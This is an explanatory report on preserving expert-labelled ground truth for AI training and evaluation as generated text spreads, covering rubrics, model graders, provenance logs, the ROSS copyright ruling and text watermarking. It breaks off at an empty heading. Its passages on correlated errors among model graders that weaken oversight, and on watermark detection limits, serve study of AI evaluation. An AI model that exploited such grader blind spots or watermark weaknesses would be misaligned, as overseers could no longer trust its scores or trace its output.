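# Keeping expert ground truth available when the web fills with generated text

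## What expert ground truth is and how alignment work uses it

Expert ground truth is an answer, label or grade that people treat as correct because someone qualified produced or verified it. Examples include a radiologist's reading of a scan and a tax lawyer's finding that a memo cites the wrong statute. AI developers use such judgments to train and test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, relies heavily on experts because most readers cannot tell a sound answer to a specialist question from one that merely reads well. OpenAI counts more than 230 million people who ask ChatGPT health or wellness questions each week, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Why ChatGPT Health worries — and excites — physicians*, and 260 physicians worked with the company on a separate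 health service.

Experts now do this work surrounded by generated text, meaning text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote. Contamination occurs when someone presents generated material in a source or label as human work. A developer who pays for a doctor's judgment and unknowingly receives a model's does not get what they paid for, even if the answer is right.

### How developers use expert judgment

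In the simplest use of expert ground truth, an expert writes a good answer and developers train the model to imitate it. Writing these answers is slow and expensive. For *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended legal tasks, three legal experts worked in turn on each question's reference answer and marking scheme. Each expert's work cost $44.10 to $73.50 per question, for a total of about $130 to $220.

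Comparing two answers takes less time than writing one, so developers also ask experts which of a pair is better. Each choice is a label, meaning any recorded judgment on an item, such as a diagnosis or a pass mark. Developers use many of these preference labels to fit a reward model, a second model that assigns each answer a number *r*. The usual fitting rule sets the probability that the expert prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so an answer that scores two points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot toward answers that get high numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model lists preference selection among the jobs that the company engages workers to do through data platforms. It also lists synthetic data from other models among the training material, so training on model output is ordinary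 practice when the developer knows it is there.

Readers can't tell from a single number why an answer got its score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how developers moved from overall verdicts to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for scoring an answer. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 lawyers and finance professionals wrote the criteria. Each question got 10 to 30 of them, weighted from −10 to 10, with negative weights penalising faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Independent experts later agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid. The final score depends a good deal on how the criteria are combined. On a legal test that Anthropic ran, Claude Fable 5.1 met about 91% of the individual criteria but met every criterion on only 19% of the tasks.

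Rubrics can serve as a reward in training or as a test. Tests also use answer keys, fixed lists of correct answers that need no judgment at marking time. For longer answers, developers now mostly use a model grader, a language model that scores answers in place of a person, and ask experts to spot-check it. In the check by Akyürek and colleagues, two experts and several models graded the same answers to 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.589 between the two experts. The grader did well by this measure, but the experts disagreed enough to be a rather imprecise standard.

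Much of this work relies on a few collections of labels. The main one in medicine is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with more than 48,000 criteria written by physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's generated medical overviews, after checking the model grader against 6,200 physician grades from the same source. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapted HealthBench for Japan and tested candidate graders against a gold set, a small collection of items with carefully verified expert labels that developers use to check everything else. It found that every candidate graded more harshly than the gold set. A systematic flaw in the original physicians' judgments would carry over into all of these projects.

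### One question, from source to test

Suppose a man who takes sertraline, an antidepressant, hurts his back and asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen. The chatbot's developer hires a pharmacist to supply the expert judgment. She looks up the two drugs in a reference database and reads that each raises the risk of bleeding, particularly in the stomach, and that taking them together raises it further.

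She turns this into a rubric. An answer earns 8 points for mentioning the bleeding risk, 5 for suggesting paracetamol first and 4 for asking about ulcers or blood thinners. It loses 9 for calling the combination safe without conditions. An answer that mentions bleeding and suggests paracetamol gets 13 of the 17 available points, a score of 0.76. One that just tells the man to go ahead gets a negative total, which counts as zero. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the better answer. Months later, the developer includes a nearly identical question in a test. A model grades the answers using the pharmacist's criteria, and another pharmacist checks a sample of the grades.

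The chatbot's training used only the score, so it kept no link to the database page on which all of this depends. To keep that link, the developer would need provenance, which is a checkable record of where an item came from, who made it and when, and what anyone changed.

### Four ways the label can fail

Suppose first that the pharmacist works carefully from a database page that a model wrote. The publisher used the model to summarise the literature without disclosing it, and the summary omits the warning, so her label is wrong even though she gave it honestly. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a hospital. A patient has a slight pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can collapse it), but an AI-assisted report records no acute findings. The report stays in the patient's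 record, and developers later use it as training data. The patient is hypothetical, but the paper cites a figure of 31.5% of US hospitals with generative AI in clinical workflows by 2024. Its experiments concern model collapse, the loss of rare content and accuracy when developers train models repeatedly on model output.

Chatbots can also pass false sources on to experts. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg uploaded two fake studies of an invented skin disease, "bixonimania". Within weeks, Futurism reported, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were describing the disease as real, and peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake studies. The episode shows that a fake upload can reach the scholarly literature, but because the team planted the studies on purpose, it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

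A different failure occurs if the pharmacist, who earns a fee per item, pastes the question into a chatbot and submits the answer as her own. Detectors, which are classifiers that estimate from style alone whether a text is generated, are little help because a multiple-choice label has no style to examine, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They also grant that labels made with a model's help are sometimes more accurate than human ones. But the developer paid for a judgment independent of the models and didn't get one. Generated labels are less of a problem when they are disclosed, because people who use the dataset then know how it was made. For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) used a small OpenAI model to turn medical reviews into 16,501 questions with verdicts, and they disclosed this.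 They also had two people check a sample of 100, in which 92% of the verdicts were right.

Labels made entirely by humans can also be wrong. The pharmacist may misread the entry, or she may use a different database from her colleague's. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* compared three interaction databases and found 1,684 potential interactions, of which only 318, or 18.9%, appeared in all three. One database rated as mild 110 interactions that another rated as severe. *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* also found frequent disagreement for antidepressants of the same type as sertraline, and attributed this partly to different data sources and update schedules. Two conscientious pharmacists could therefore produce opposite labels without using AI, and anyone who blames a bad label on contamination has to rule out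 these causes first.

Finally, a label can be correct when it is made and wrong later. Vladika and colleagues used reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools evidence from medical studies. Among 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, the verdict changed on 512. In 2011, for example, reviewers could not say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children; by 2019 they thought the drugs might help a little. A third is probably too high for medicine as a whole, since most Cochrane reviews are never updated and those that are tend to cover unsettled questions. Still, earlier research on such reviews found changes in 20 to 30%.

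Developers also can't simply rely on a model to update an ageing gold set. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, detected a change in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it into its advice in 77.9%. Another model graded the responses, but two clinicians who reviewed 300 of them found the same kind of gap.

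The four failures need different fixes. A second pharmacist would catch the first one's slip, but not an error from a generated page that both had read. An archive of texts written before chatbots excludes generated sources, but it becomes more outdated every year.

### Why shared errors are the particular danger

Bad labels hurt any machine-learning project, but in alignment the label is often the only check on the model. If the label comes from the same kind of system as the model, an error common to both looks like agreement. In the example of the man with the sore back, this could happen if one model summarised the source, another produced the label and another graded the final answer, and the training data for all three included the same careless web pages. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, the grader passes the answer and the test score goes up, with no disagreement to prompt anyone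 to investigate.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, across 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against a third by chance. When the researchers used one model's answers in place of the real answer key, stronger models looked worse than they were, and weaker models looked better because the substitute key marked shared mistakes as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models used as graders give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve.

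Adding more judges helps less than one would hope because their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measure this with an effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They made ten judges by prompting each of five open-weight models (which anyone can download) in two ways. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Together they were worth 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

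These figures can mislead if the reference label is wrong, because good judges will then all be marked wrong on the same item, raising the correlation even though they made no mistake. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and saw little change for their ten weaker judges. But a few bad labels would distort the results much more for judges that miss only 8% of items. To tell whether the judges share a blind spot or the label is wrong, someone has to recheck the item with better evidence than the models have. Hossain and colleagues propose measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples, which also requires better evidence than the models have and works only if none of the examples were secretly generated by a model.

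To avoid circular evaluation, *Health-SCORE* (2026) trained models with one set of criteria and tested them on a separate set written by people. *JHealthBench-L* also reports a second grader's ranking when the grader and a graded model share a developer. Anthropic graded Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench with its own Claude Opus 4.8, so the test's independence comes almost entirely from the physicians who wrote the criteria.

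### What finally settles a question

An expert's judgment usually stands in for stronger evidence, which varies by field. In medicine, that evidence is what happens to patients or what a pathologist finds in the tissue. For a suspected tumour, a biopsy can serve as the reference standard, the agreed procedure that determines the correct answer for each test case. The ibuprofen question has no such simple test. One patient who takes both drugs and feels fine proves very little, so researchers have to count bleeds across large groups. For years, the pharmacist's reading of incomplete evidence may be the best answer available.

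Lawyers look to binding authority, meaning a statute or the ruling of a court that other courts must follow. A rule that decides a case in one state may have no force in the next, so Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at the jurisdiction in their questions. The finished set covers 114 countries and territories. Statutes and rulings are officially published, so a lawyer can check a suspicious citation against the court's own records. But until a judge decides how a rule applies to a client's messy facts, lawyers can offer only professional opinion.

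Some scientific questions can be settled without expert opinion. A computer can check a formal proof, and an experiment can contradict every expert. In one test that Anthropic reports, models rank mutant proteins and are scored against laboratory measurements. Another includes biology problems that human experts failed to solve but that have objective answers. Contamination is a smaller worry for these answer keys, as long as the measurements are real. It is most serious in medical advice and applied law, where a qualified person's judgment may be the only ground truth available for a long time.

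### Four answers and four disputes

People have proposed four ways to keep expert ground truth usable. The first is to protect archives that predate widespread generated text and to record where later text came from. The second is to mark generated text when it is produced, for instance with a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone with the key can detect. The third is for developers to pay experts for new judgments, under conditions that make it hard for them to submit a chatbot's work as their own. The fourth is to use fewer human labels, with models and objective checks doing most of the grading and experts maintaining a small gold set.

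The choice among these approaches depends on four questions. The first is how much specialist writing is already model-generated. If the share is still small, ordinary care with sources may be enough for now, and sealed archives seem less urgent. The second is whether generated text does harm in training. Marking all of it is a large undertaking, and the case for doing so weakens if developers can mix it in safely. The third is whether a buyer can tell who did the work. If not, money for new judgments may simply buy more model output. The fourth is how reliable experts are. If they often contradict one another, a large stock of their labels is worth less than its price suggests, and even a small gold set will need more than one expert per item.

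## The case for protected archives and traceable records

Supporters of protected archives treat specialist text from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as an irreplaceable reserve. A medical textbook from 2019 may contain mistakes, but none that a chatbot introduced. A publisher can commission a new textbook today, but its authors will have spent years reading generated text and may use a model to draft it. Once the old edition disappears or someone silently updates it, nobody can recover it. Supporters would also add later work to the reserve if someone documented its human origin at the time.

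Old text is useful mainly because current models had no influence on it. Much of it is no better written or checked than new text. A radiologist who read a scan in 2018 could not have taken her answer from a chatbot, so if a 2026 model agrees with her, that is some evidence that both are right. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers have trained models on a lot of old public text, and a model may repeat a 2018 error because the error was in its training data. The most valuable archives for testing are therefore those that never reached the web, such as a hospital's own files.

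Late 2022 is also a rough boundary. Companies were selling marketing copy generated with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, by 2021, and machine translation had filled many web pages long before that. Still, few doctors or lawyers could have drafted their work with a chatbot before ChatGPT, so the date is reasonable for specialist text.

### The comparison with steel

*The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) credits John Graham-Cumming, a former chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, with a popular comparison between text from before generative AI and steel from before nuclear testing. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after 1945 that air carried radioactive particles from nuclear tests, which made newer steel slightly radioactive. Some specialist jobs therefore need steel made before 1945, according to Chemistry World's *Low-background steel*. Builders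 of sensitive radiation detectors took some of their steel from sunken warships.

Graham-Cumming runs a website that catalogues the textual equivalent. Its entries include a large library of out-of-copyright books, the photographs held by the Library of Congress, and the Arctic Code Vault, a copy of open source software that the code-hosting company GitHub stored in a disused coal mine in February 2020. The site also lists wordfreq, a database of how often people use particular words. Robyn Speer, who maintains wordfreq, stopped updating it in 2024 because generated text had made the web a poor guide to how people write.

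The comparison with steel fails in a few places. Countries mostly stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after 1963, radiation fell, and ordinary new steel now serves for most purposes, but there is no obvious reason to expect generated text to fade in the same way. A laboratory can also measure the radioactivity of a steel plate, whereas detectors can only estimate a paragraph's origin from its style, so buyers of text depend much more on records of where it came from. Finally, old steel gets used up, but anyone with a text file can copy it, so old text is scarce only when its owners won't share it.

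In *Legal Aspects of Access to Human-Generated Data and Other Essential Inputs for AI Training* (2024), John Burden, Maurice Chiodo and colleagues argue that developers need uncontaminated human data to avoid model collapse, and that companies which gathered theirs before 2022 have an advantage that newcomers can't match by working harder. They therefore want the law to treat such data as an essential input and give others a right of access to it. The argument depends on contamination doing real harm in training, which researchers dispute. It also raises the practical question of who would hold the data. A central public store would be a target for thieves and political interference. One alternative is federated learning, in which the owner keeps the data and lets others train on it without receiving a copy.

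### How a record becomes checkable

An archive is only useful as a reserve if outsiders can check its dates and contents. The usual method begins with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. Anyone who kept the hash can compute it again years later and compare the two to see whether the file has changed.

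A hash does not record when a file was written, so someone could write a page tonight, put "2019" at the top and hash it. To establish a date, the archivist sends the hash to a timestamping authority, an outside service that adds the current time and signs the pair with its own key. The authority never sees the file. Its timestamp shows that the file existed by that moment, so a timestamp from 2026 cannot show that a text predates 2022. For old material, an archive needs evidence from the period, such as a printed copy in a library or a dated copy from an independent web crawler.

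The author then signs a statement of who wrote the text and what help they had, together with the file's hash, using a private key that only she should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that her key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the statement since. A certificate, perhaps from her hospital, connects the public key to her name, and that connection is only as reliable as the hospital's care in handing out keys. If the authority also timestamps her signature, the signature remains credible even if someone later steals the key.

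Later changes go into a log. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so the hash for entry *n* is h_n = H(h_(n−1) ‖ e_n), where H is the hash function, e_n is the new entry and ‖ means joining the two. If someone alters the third entry, its hash no longer matches the value stored in the fourth. The log's operator could hide the change by rebuilding every entry from the third onward, so outsiders also need to keep copies of recent hashes.

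Archives have to renew these protections. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and anyone still relying on that older function had to hash and timestamp their records again. A collection intended for fifty years of use will probably need new hashes and timestamps more than once.

### A signed report and a drafting tool

Suppose a radiologist reports a chest scan on a Tuesday in March 2026. She writes that the patient has a 6-millimetre nodule in the right lung and recommends another scan in six to twelve months. That afternoon a junior doctor uses a drafting tool to shorten the report for the patient's family doctor. The hospital's log might look like this:

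| Time | What enters the log | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| 9:10 | Hash of the original report, with a statement that the radiologist wrote it without a drafting tool | Radiologist |
| 9:11 | Timestamp for that hash and signature | Outside authority |
| 14:30 | Hash of the shorter version, a link to the original, and the name and version of the drafting tool | Hospital's reporting software |
| 14:32 | Approval of the shorter version | Junior doctor |

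The shorter version mentions "a small nodule, probably benign" and leaves out the repeat scan. A year later, the hospital licenses its reports to a developer training a model to recommend follow-up. If the hospital kept only the latest text, the developer receives the shorter version under the radiologist's name, and a model trained on it learns that such a nodule needs no follow-up. If the hospital kept the log, the developer hashes the text, finds it doesn't match the 9:10 entry, and follows the link back to what the radiologist wrote.

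The hospital also needs to add a long random number to each report before hashing it, and to keep that number secret. Reports of normal scans are often almost identical, so without the number, an outsider who saw the log could guess the wording, hash the guess and find out that a particular patient's scan was clear.

The signature at 9:10 shows that someone with the radiologist's key signed this exact text. Together with the timestamp, it also shows that the text existed by 9:11 and that any later copy that fails the check differs from it. Neither shows how she reached her conclusion. If at 9:05 she had asked a chatbot on her phone to interpret the scan, glanced at the answer and typed it out, the log would be identical, and her statement might still be true on a narrow reading of "drafting tool". The signature would also be valid if she had used the hospital's own tool and lied about it.

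If a radiologist signs a false statement that she interpreted the images herself, her name is on it. She could lose her licence, which gives her a reason not to sign, and if the truth comes out, the hospital knows which other reports to recheck. This accountability is useful, but a signature doesn't prove that she did the thinking. A developer who needs to know that has to find other evidence, such as a record of how long she looked at the images.

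### Credentials for files and for datasets

C2PA, an open standard from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, packages statements about a file, such as what software made it and whether a generative model took part, with a signature and a hash that ties them to the file. Different companies' software can read the package, which the coalition publicly calls Content Credentials. When someone edits the file in compatible software, the new package refers back to the old one. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the EU Code of Practice's requirement for signed, time-stamped metadata on generated content.

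It works best for images, video and PDFs, because those formats have room for extra data. Plain text doesn't, so an author can store the package in a separate file, which is easily lost, or, under recent versions of the standard, use software that writes it into the text as invisible Unicode characters. These often survive copying and pasting, but they don't survive retyping or the programs developers routinely use to strip unusual characters from web text before training. If a copy editor corrects one word, the hash stops matching.

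Text that has lost its credential looks like any other text, so a missing credential is no evidence that a model wrote it. For a legal memo or a medical answer, the practical solution is to store the credential in a database with the text and deliver both together. This works between a hospital and a developer who have a contract, but it does little for a paragraph that has passed through several websites.

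Companies that trade in data also need to describe whole collections. In 2024 the Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published provenance standards for doing so. Whoever issues a dataset fills in a common set of fields for its source, the period it comes from, how it was produced, and the licence and consent for its use. A buyer can then reject a dataset with no consent record before paying anyone to inspect it.

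A dataset form includes only what the issuer knows and is willing to admit. A hospital that sells 40,000 radiology reports could honestly describe them as dictated by doctors, unaware that a drafting tool had shortened 9,000 of them. The form therefore has to come with a log for each report, because a buyer with only a general description can't tell which reports the tool changed.

### Who can use the archives

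Some specialist text is open to everyone. Harvard Law School's library put about 6.7 million US court decisions online and lifted its last restrictions on bulk use in 2024. In 2025 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text that includes research papers. But an open licence doesn't show when a text was written, and the Common Pile includes text from after 2022. A developer who wants only the older text has to trust the date on each item.

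Other archives are closing, which Fagan (2026), in *Training Data Governance*, connects to AI summaries in search results. People who read a summary are less likely to visit the source site, so publishers lose income and respond with paywalls, technical restrictions and lawsuits. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) measured part of this change. Within about a year, site owners had fully closed more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text, to AI training, compared with about 5% of all the text in C4. These well-maintained sites are also the most likely to employ experts.

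Some publishers, including The New York Times, have also blocked the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves dated copies of web pages. They worry that AI companies will take their articles from the library instead. Their concern is understandable, but the block makes provenance harder to establish. A dated copy held by an independent party is one of the few ways to prove what a page contained on a given day, and nobody can make that copy later.

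European law gives researchers and developers some freedom to mine text, but only text they can already access lawfully. An owner who refuses access can therefore often decide who mines it. In the United States, the argument has centred on fair use, which lets people copy protected work without permission for certain purposes. The first appeals court to apply fair use to AI training did so in a case about expert labels.

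### The ROSS ruling

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for legal questions. It already had about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns, but it lacked a way to teach its program which passage answers which question. The headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, contain a great deal of this knowledge. They are short summaries in which editors state a point of law and link it to the relevant passage. ROSS asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters refused, according to *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), the law firm Skadden's account of an earlier ruling in the case.

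ROSS then hired LegalEase to make training material. According to Montgomery-Reeves's opinion for the appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, with each passage graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters based questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had already linked to the headnote, so many of ROSS's best labels in effect repeated the judgments of Westlaw's editors.

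On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld a decision that ROSS had infringed Thomson Reuters's copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The trial judge had started with 2,830 headnotes that ROSS's own expert said were worded much like the memo questions, and kept those where copying was beyond reasonable dispute. ROSS argued that the headnotes were too close to the judicial opinions to deserve protection. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court disagreed because the editors had chosen which point to cover, which facts to include and how to word them. It called ROSS's use "minimally transformative at best" because the training was for a product that competed with Westlaw.

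The opinion applies most directly to a developer who uses a publisher's expert material to build a rival to that publisher. ROSS's program only returned passages from existing opinions, and the court emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Lawyers still expect others to test the court's reasoning in pending cases. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The worry is reasonable because a general chatbot that answers legal questions competes with Westlaw to some extent, but a court would also have to consider the many other things the chatbot does.

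Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not cover wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The criticism has some merit here, because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language and to keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible, which leaves limited room for variety. But two editors could easily pick different points from the same long opinion.

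The public can therefore use the court opinions, while Thomson Reuters controls the expert judgments in its headnotes. It has itself trained an AI search feature on those headnotes. This is close to the advantage that Burden and colleagues fear, and giving a competitor the access they propose would probably take new legislation in the United States. Such legislation would involve a trade-off, because Thomson Reuters pays editors to write headnotes for new cases and has less reason to do so if rivals can take them. A right of access that covered only older material, or that required a fee, would weaken that incentive less.

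### What happens as an archive ages

The most serious objection to a frozen archive is that expert knowledge changes. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel whose advice guides American doctors, recommended a mammogram every two years from the age of 50 and left women in their forties to decide for themselves. In April 2024 it lowered the starting age to 40. A 43-year-old who consulted a model trained only on an archive closed in 2022 would get the outdated advice that screening was optional, even though the archive contained no generated text.

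A single court ruling can make a legal archive out of date. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and thousands of later decisions relied on that rule. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. An archive from 2022 therefore contains almost forty years of careful, human-written text explaining a rule that judges no longer follow.

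In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007), Kaveh Shojania and colleagues followed 100 reviews of medical evidence and looked for new findings important enough to call for an update. The median review lasted 5.5 years before it needed one. If reviews go out of date at a steady rate, the share still current after *t* years is 2^(−t/5.5), or about 60% after four years. Many updates would change the size of an effect without changing the doctor's advice, so the other 40% probably overstates how much of an archive becomes harmful, though the harmful share is still too large to ignore.

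Supporters reply that an archive can grow without losing its value as a reserve, because the archivist never overwrites an entry. When the mammogram advice changes, she adds the 2024 recommendation with its own date, author and signature, and links it to the 2016 version. Developers can then use the newest entry for current advice, or the older one if they want text from before chatbots, knowing that its advice is out of date. Test questions can also include dates, so that "from 50" remains the right answer to a question about 2018.

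A flag that marks old entries as obsolete is not enough. When the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, it said it was not calling into question earlier cases that had relied on *Chevron*. A 1990s decision that upheld a particular regulation can therefore still stand, even though a judge today could not use the same reasoning. Someone with legal training has to read each important case and write down which part survives. Developers can't be very confident leaving this to a model, because Zeng and colleagues found that models have trouble applying revised medical recommendations.

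Keeping a small collection up to date is affordable. At the rate that Shojania and colleagues found, about 12% of entries need revising each year, or roughly 590 in a gold set of 5,000. If each revision cost as much as a question in *LexRubric*, $130 to $220, the total would be $77,000 to $130,000 a year. Nobody could afford to maintain millions of web pages this way. Every revision would also date from after 2022, so the archivist would have to establish that an expert did the work, which a signature alone can't prove.

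## The case for marking generated text at its source

Supporters of marking would rather have AI companies label generated text than have experts sign their own work, since there are far fewer companies than experts. A radiologist who signs her reports has to look after a signing key, and her hospital has to keep a log. With marking, each company would leave a detectable trace in everything its models write. A data collector could then run documents through a detector, discard those with a trace, and treat the rest as mostly human-written.

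Plain text easily loses a C2PA credential, so the trace has to be in the words themselves. A watermark stays with the words even if somebody retypes them. Providers could instead keep a copy of all their output and let others search it for matches, but Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that this means storing every user's conversations. Detecting a watermark typically requires only the text and a secret key.

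### The favoured-words scheme of 2023

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program then draws one at random. Most text watermarks change how the program draws the token.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the design that is easiest to follow. Before choosing each word, the program combines the preceding word with the secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, for instance half and half. The split looks random and changes with the preceding word. The program then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for each favoured word before drawing the next word. If the choice is between two equally likely words and only one is favoured, a δ of 2 raises its chance from 50% to 88%.

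Some words have no good substitute. *Necessary and Sufficient Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "Barack Obama". A strict version of the scheme, which allows only favoured words, would have to put something else after "Barack" about half the time. Adding δ is gentler, because a model that gives "Obama" a 99% probability still writes it 93% of the time in the worst case, when "Obama" is unfavoured and all the alternatives are favoured.

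Even so, averaged over all possible splits, the chance of a wrong word rises from 1% to about 2.3%. Nobody would notice this in a sentence about the weather, but it matters in a drug dose. That is a good reason to prefer the later designs, which leave the average probabilities unchanged.

### How much text the test needs

Someone who writes without the key will pick favoured words about half the time by luck. To test a passage, the collector counts the favoured words, *g*, among all *T* words and computes

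z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Here T/2 is the expected count in unmarked text and √(T/4) is its standard deviation. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the general form, in which the favoured words can be any fraction of the vocabulary. About one in 30,000 unmarked passages reaches a z of 4 by chance, so a collector who sets the threshold there will rarely discard human work.

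Suppose a marked passage has 400 words and 60% of them are favoured. Then g is 240, the expected count is 200, the standard deviation is 10, and z is 4. If only 52% are favoured, because the passage is full of drug names and doses that the model couldn't have written any other way, g is 208 and z is 0.8, a score that about one human passage in five would also reach. At 52%, the collector needs 10,000 words to get a z of 4.

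| Share of favoured words | Words needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 100 |
| 60% | 400 |
| 55% | 1,600 |
| 52% | 10,000 |
| 51% | 40,000 |

These numbers illustrate the arithmetic, not the performance of any deployed system. They follow from T = 16/(2p − 1)², where *p* is the favoured share, so halving the surplus over 50% quadruples the text required. Because passages vary, if marked passages of 400 words have an average z of 4, about half will fall below that, and catching 95% requires passages of nearly 800 words.

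A collector can catch more generated text by lowering the threshold. At a z of 2.33, the test catches about 95% of the 400-word passages with 60% favoured words, but only 6% of those with 52%, and it wrongly flags about 1% of human passages. Someone filtering the web can accept losing 1% of human text, but a journal that wants to accuse an author needs a lower rate of false accusations.

Real text also breaks the formula's assumption that each word is an independent trial. A phrase that recurs gets the same favoured words every time, so a page of boilerplate can look marked by accident. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the z-test flagged more unmarked text than theory predicted. Medical and legal documents repeat many phrases, so a careful detector has to count each repeated phrase only once.

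### Tournament sampling

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described by Dathathri and colleagues, marks text without making any word more likely on average. A program combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a random seed. From the seed it derives several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. It then runs a tournament between candidate tokens, which it draws using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the token in each pair that scores higher on the first function, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the winners and compares them on the second function, and so on until one token remains, which becomes the next token in the text.

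Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about machine learning, illustrates the method with a model completing "The weather today is cold and". The example has four candidate words and three scoring functions. The last column below gives each word's chance of winning a tournament of eight candidates with those scores.

| Word | Model's probability | Three scores | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
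| grey | 50% | 1, 0, 1 | 82% |
| overcast | 30% | 0, 1, 0 | 8% |
| gloomy | 15% | 0, 0, 1 | 8% |
| cloudy | 5% | 1, 0, 0 | 2% |

These figures come from *q*, the combined probability of the words that score 1 in a round. Each round multiplies the probability of each of those words by 2 − *q*, and the probability of every other word by 1 − *q*. In the first round, "grey" and "cloudy" score 1, so *q* is 0.55 and "grey" rises from 50% to 72.5%. It drops to 63% in the second round, where only "overcast" scores 1, and rises to 82% in the third.

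If the preceding four words or the key were different, the scores would change and "grey" might score low. Over all possible seeds, "grey" is chosen exactly 50% of the time, as it would be without the watermark. Likewise, if a model gives the correct drug dose a probability of 99%, its error rate stays at 1% on average, whereas the favoured-words scheme more than doubled it.

To check a passage, the detector recomputes each token's score under every function and averages the results. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages higher. More functions give more evidence per token, up to a point, and Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30. With 30 functions, a literal tournament would need about a billion candidates for each token, so a program can instead calculate the winning chances directly, as in the example.

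Google tested the method on live traffic, collecting users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and found no significant difference in quality between marked and unmarked answers. But the watermark makes the model's answers to a repeated question more alike, because the same key and preceding words push the model toward the same choices each time.

SynthID-Text has the same weakness as watermarking with favoured words. If the model has only one acceptable token, that token fills every place in the tournament and wins whatever its scores. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next tokens, and that training on human feedback can concentrate it further. A better model is therefore harder to watermark, particularly on questions it reliably answers correctly.

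### What European law requires

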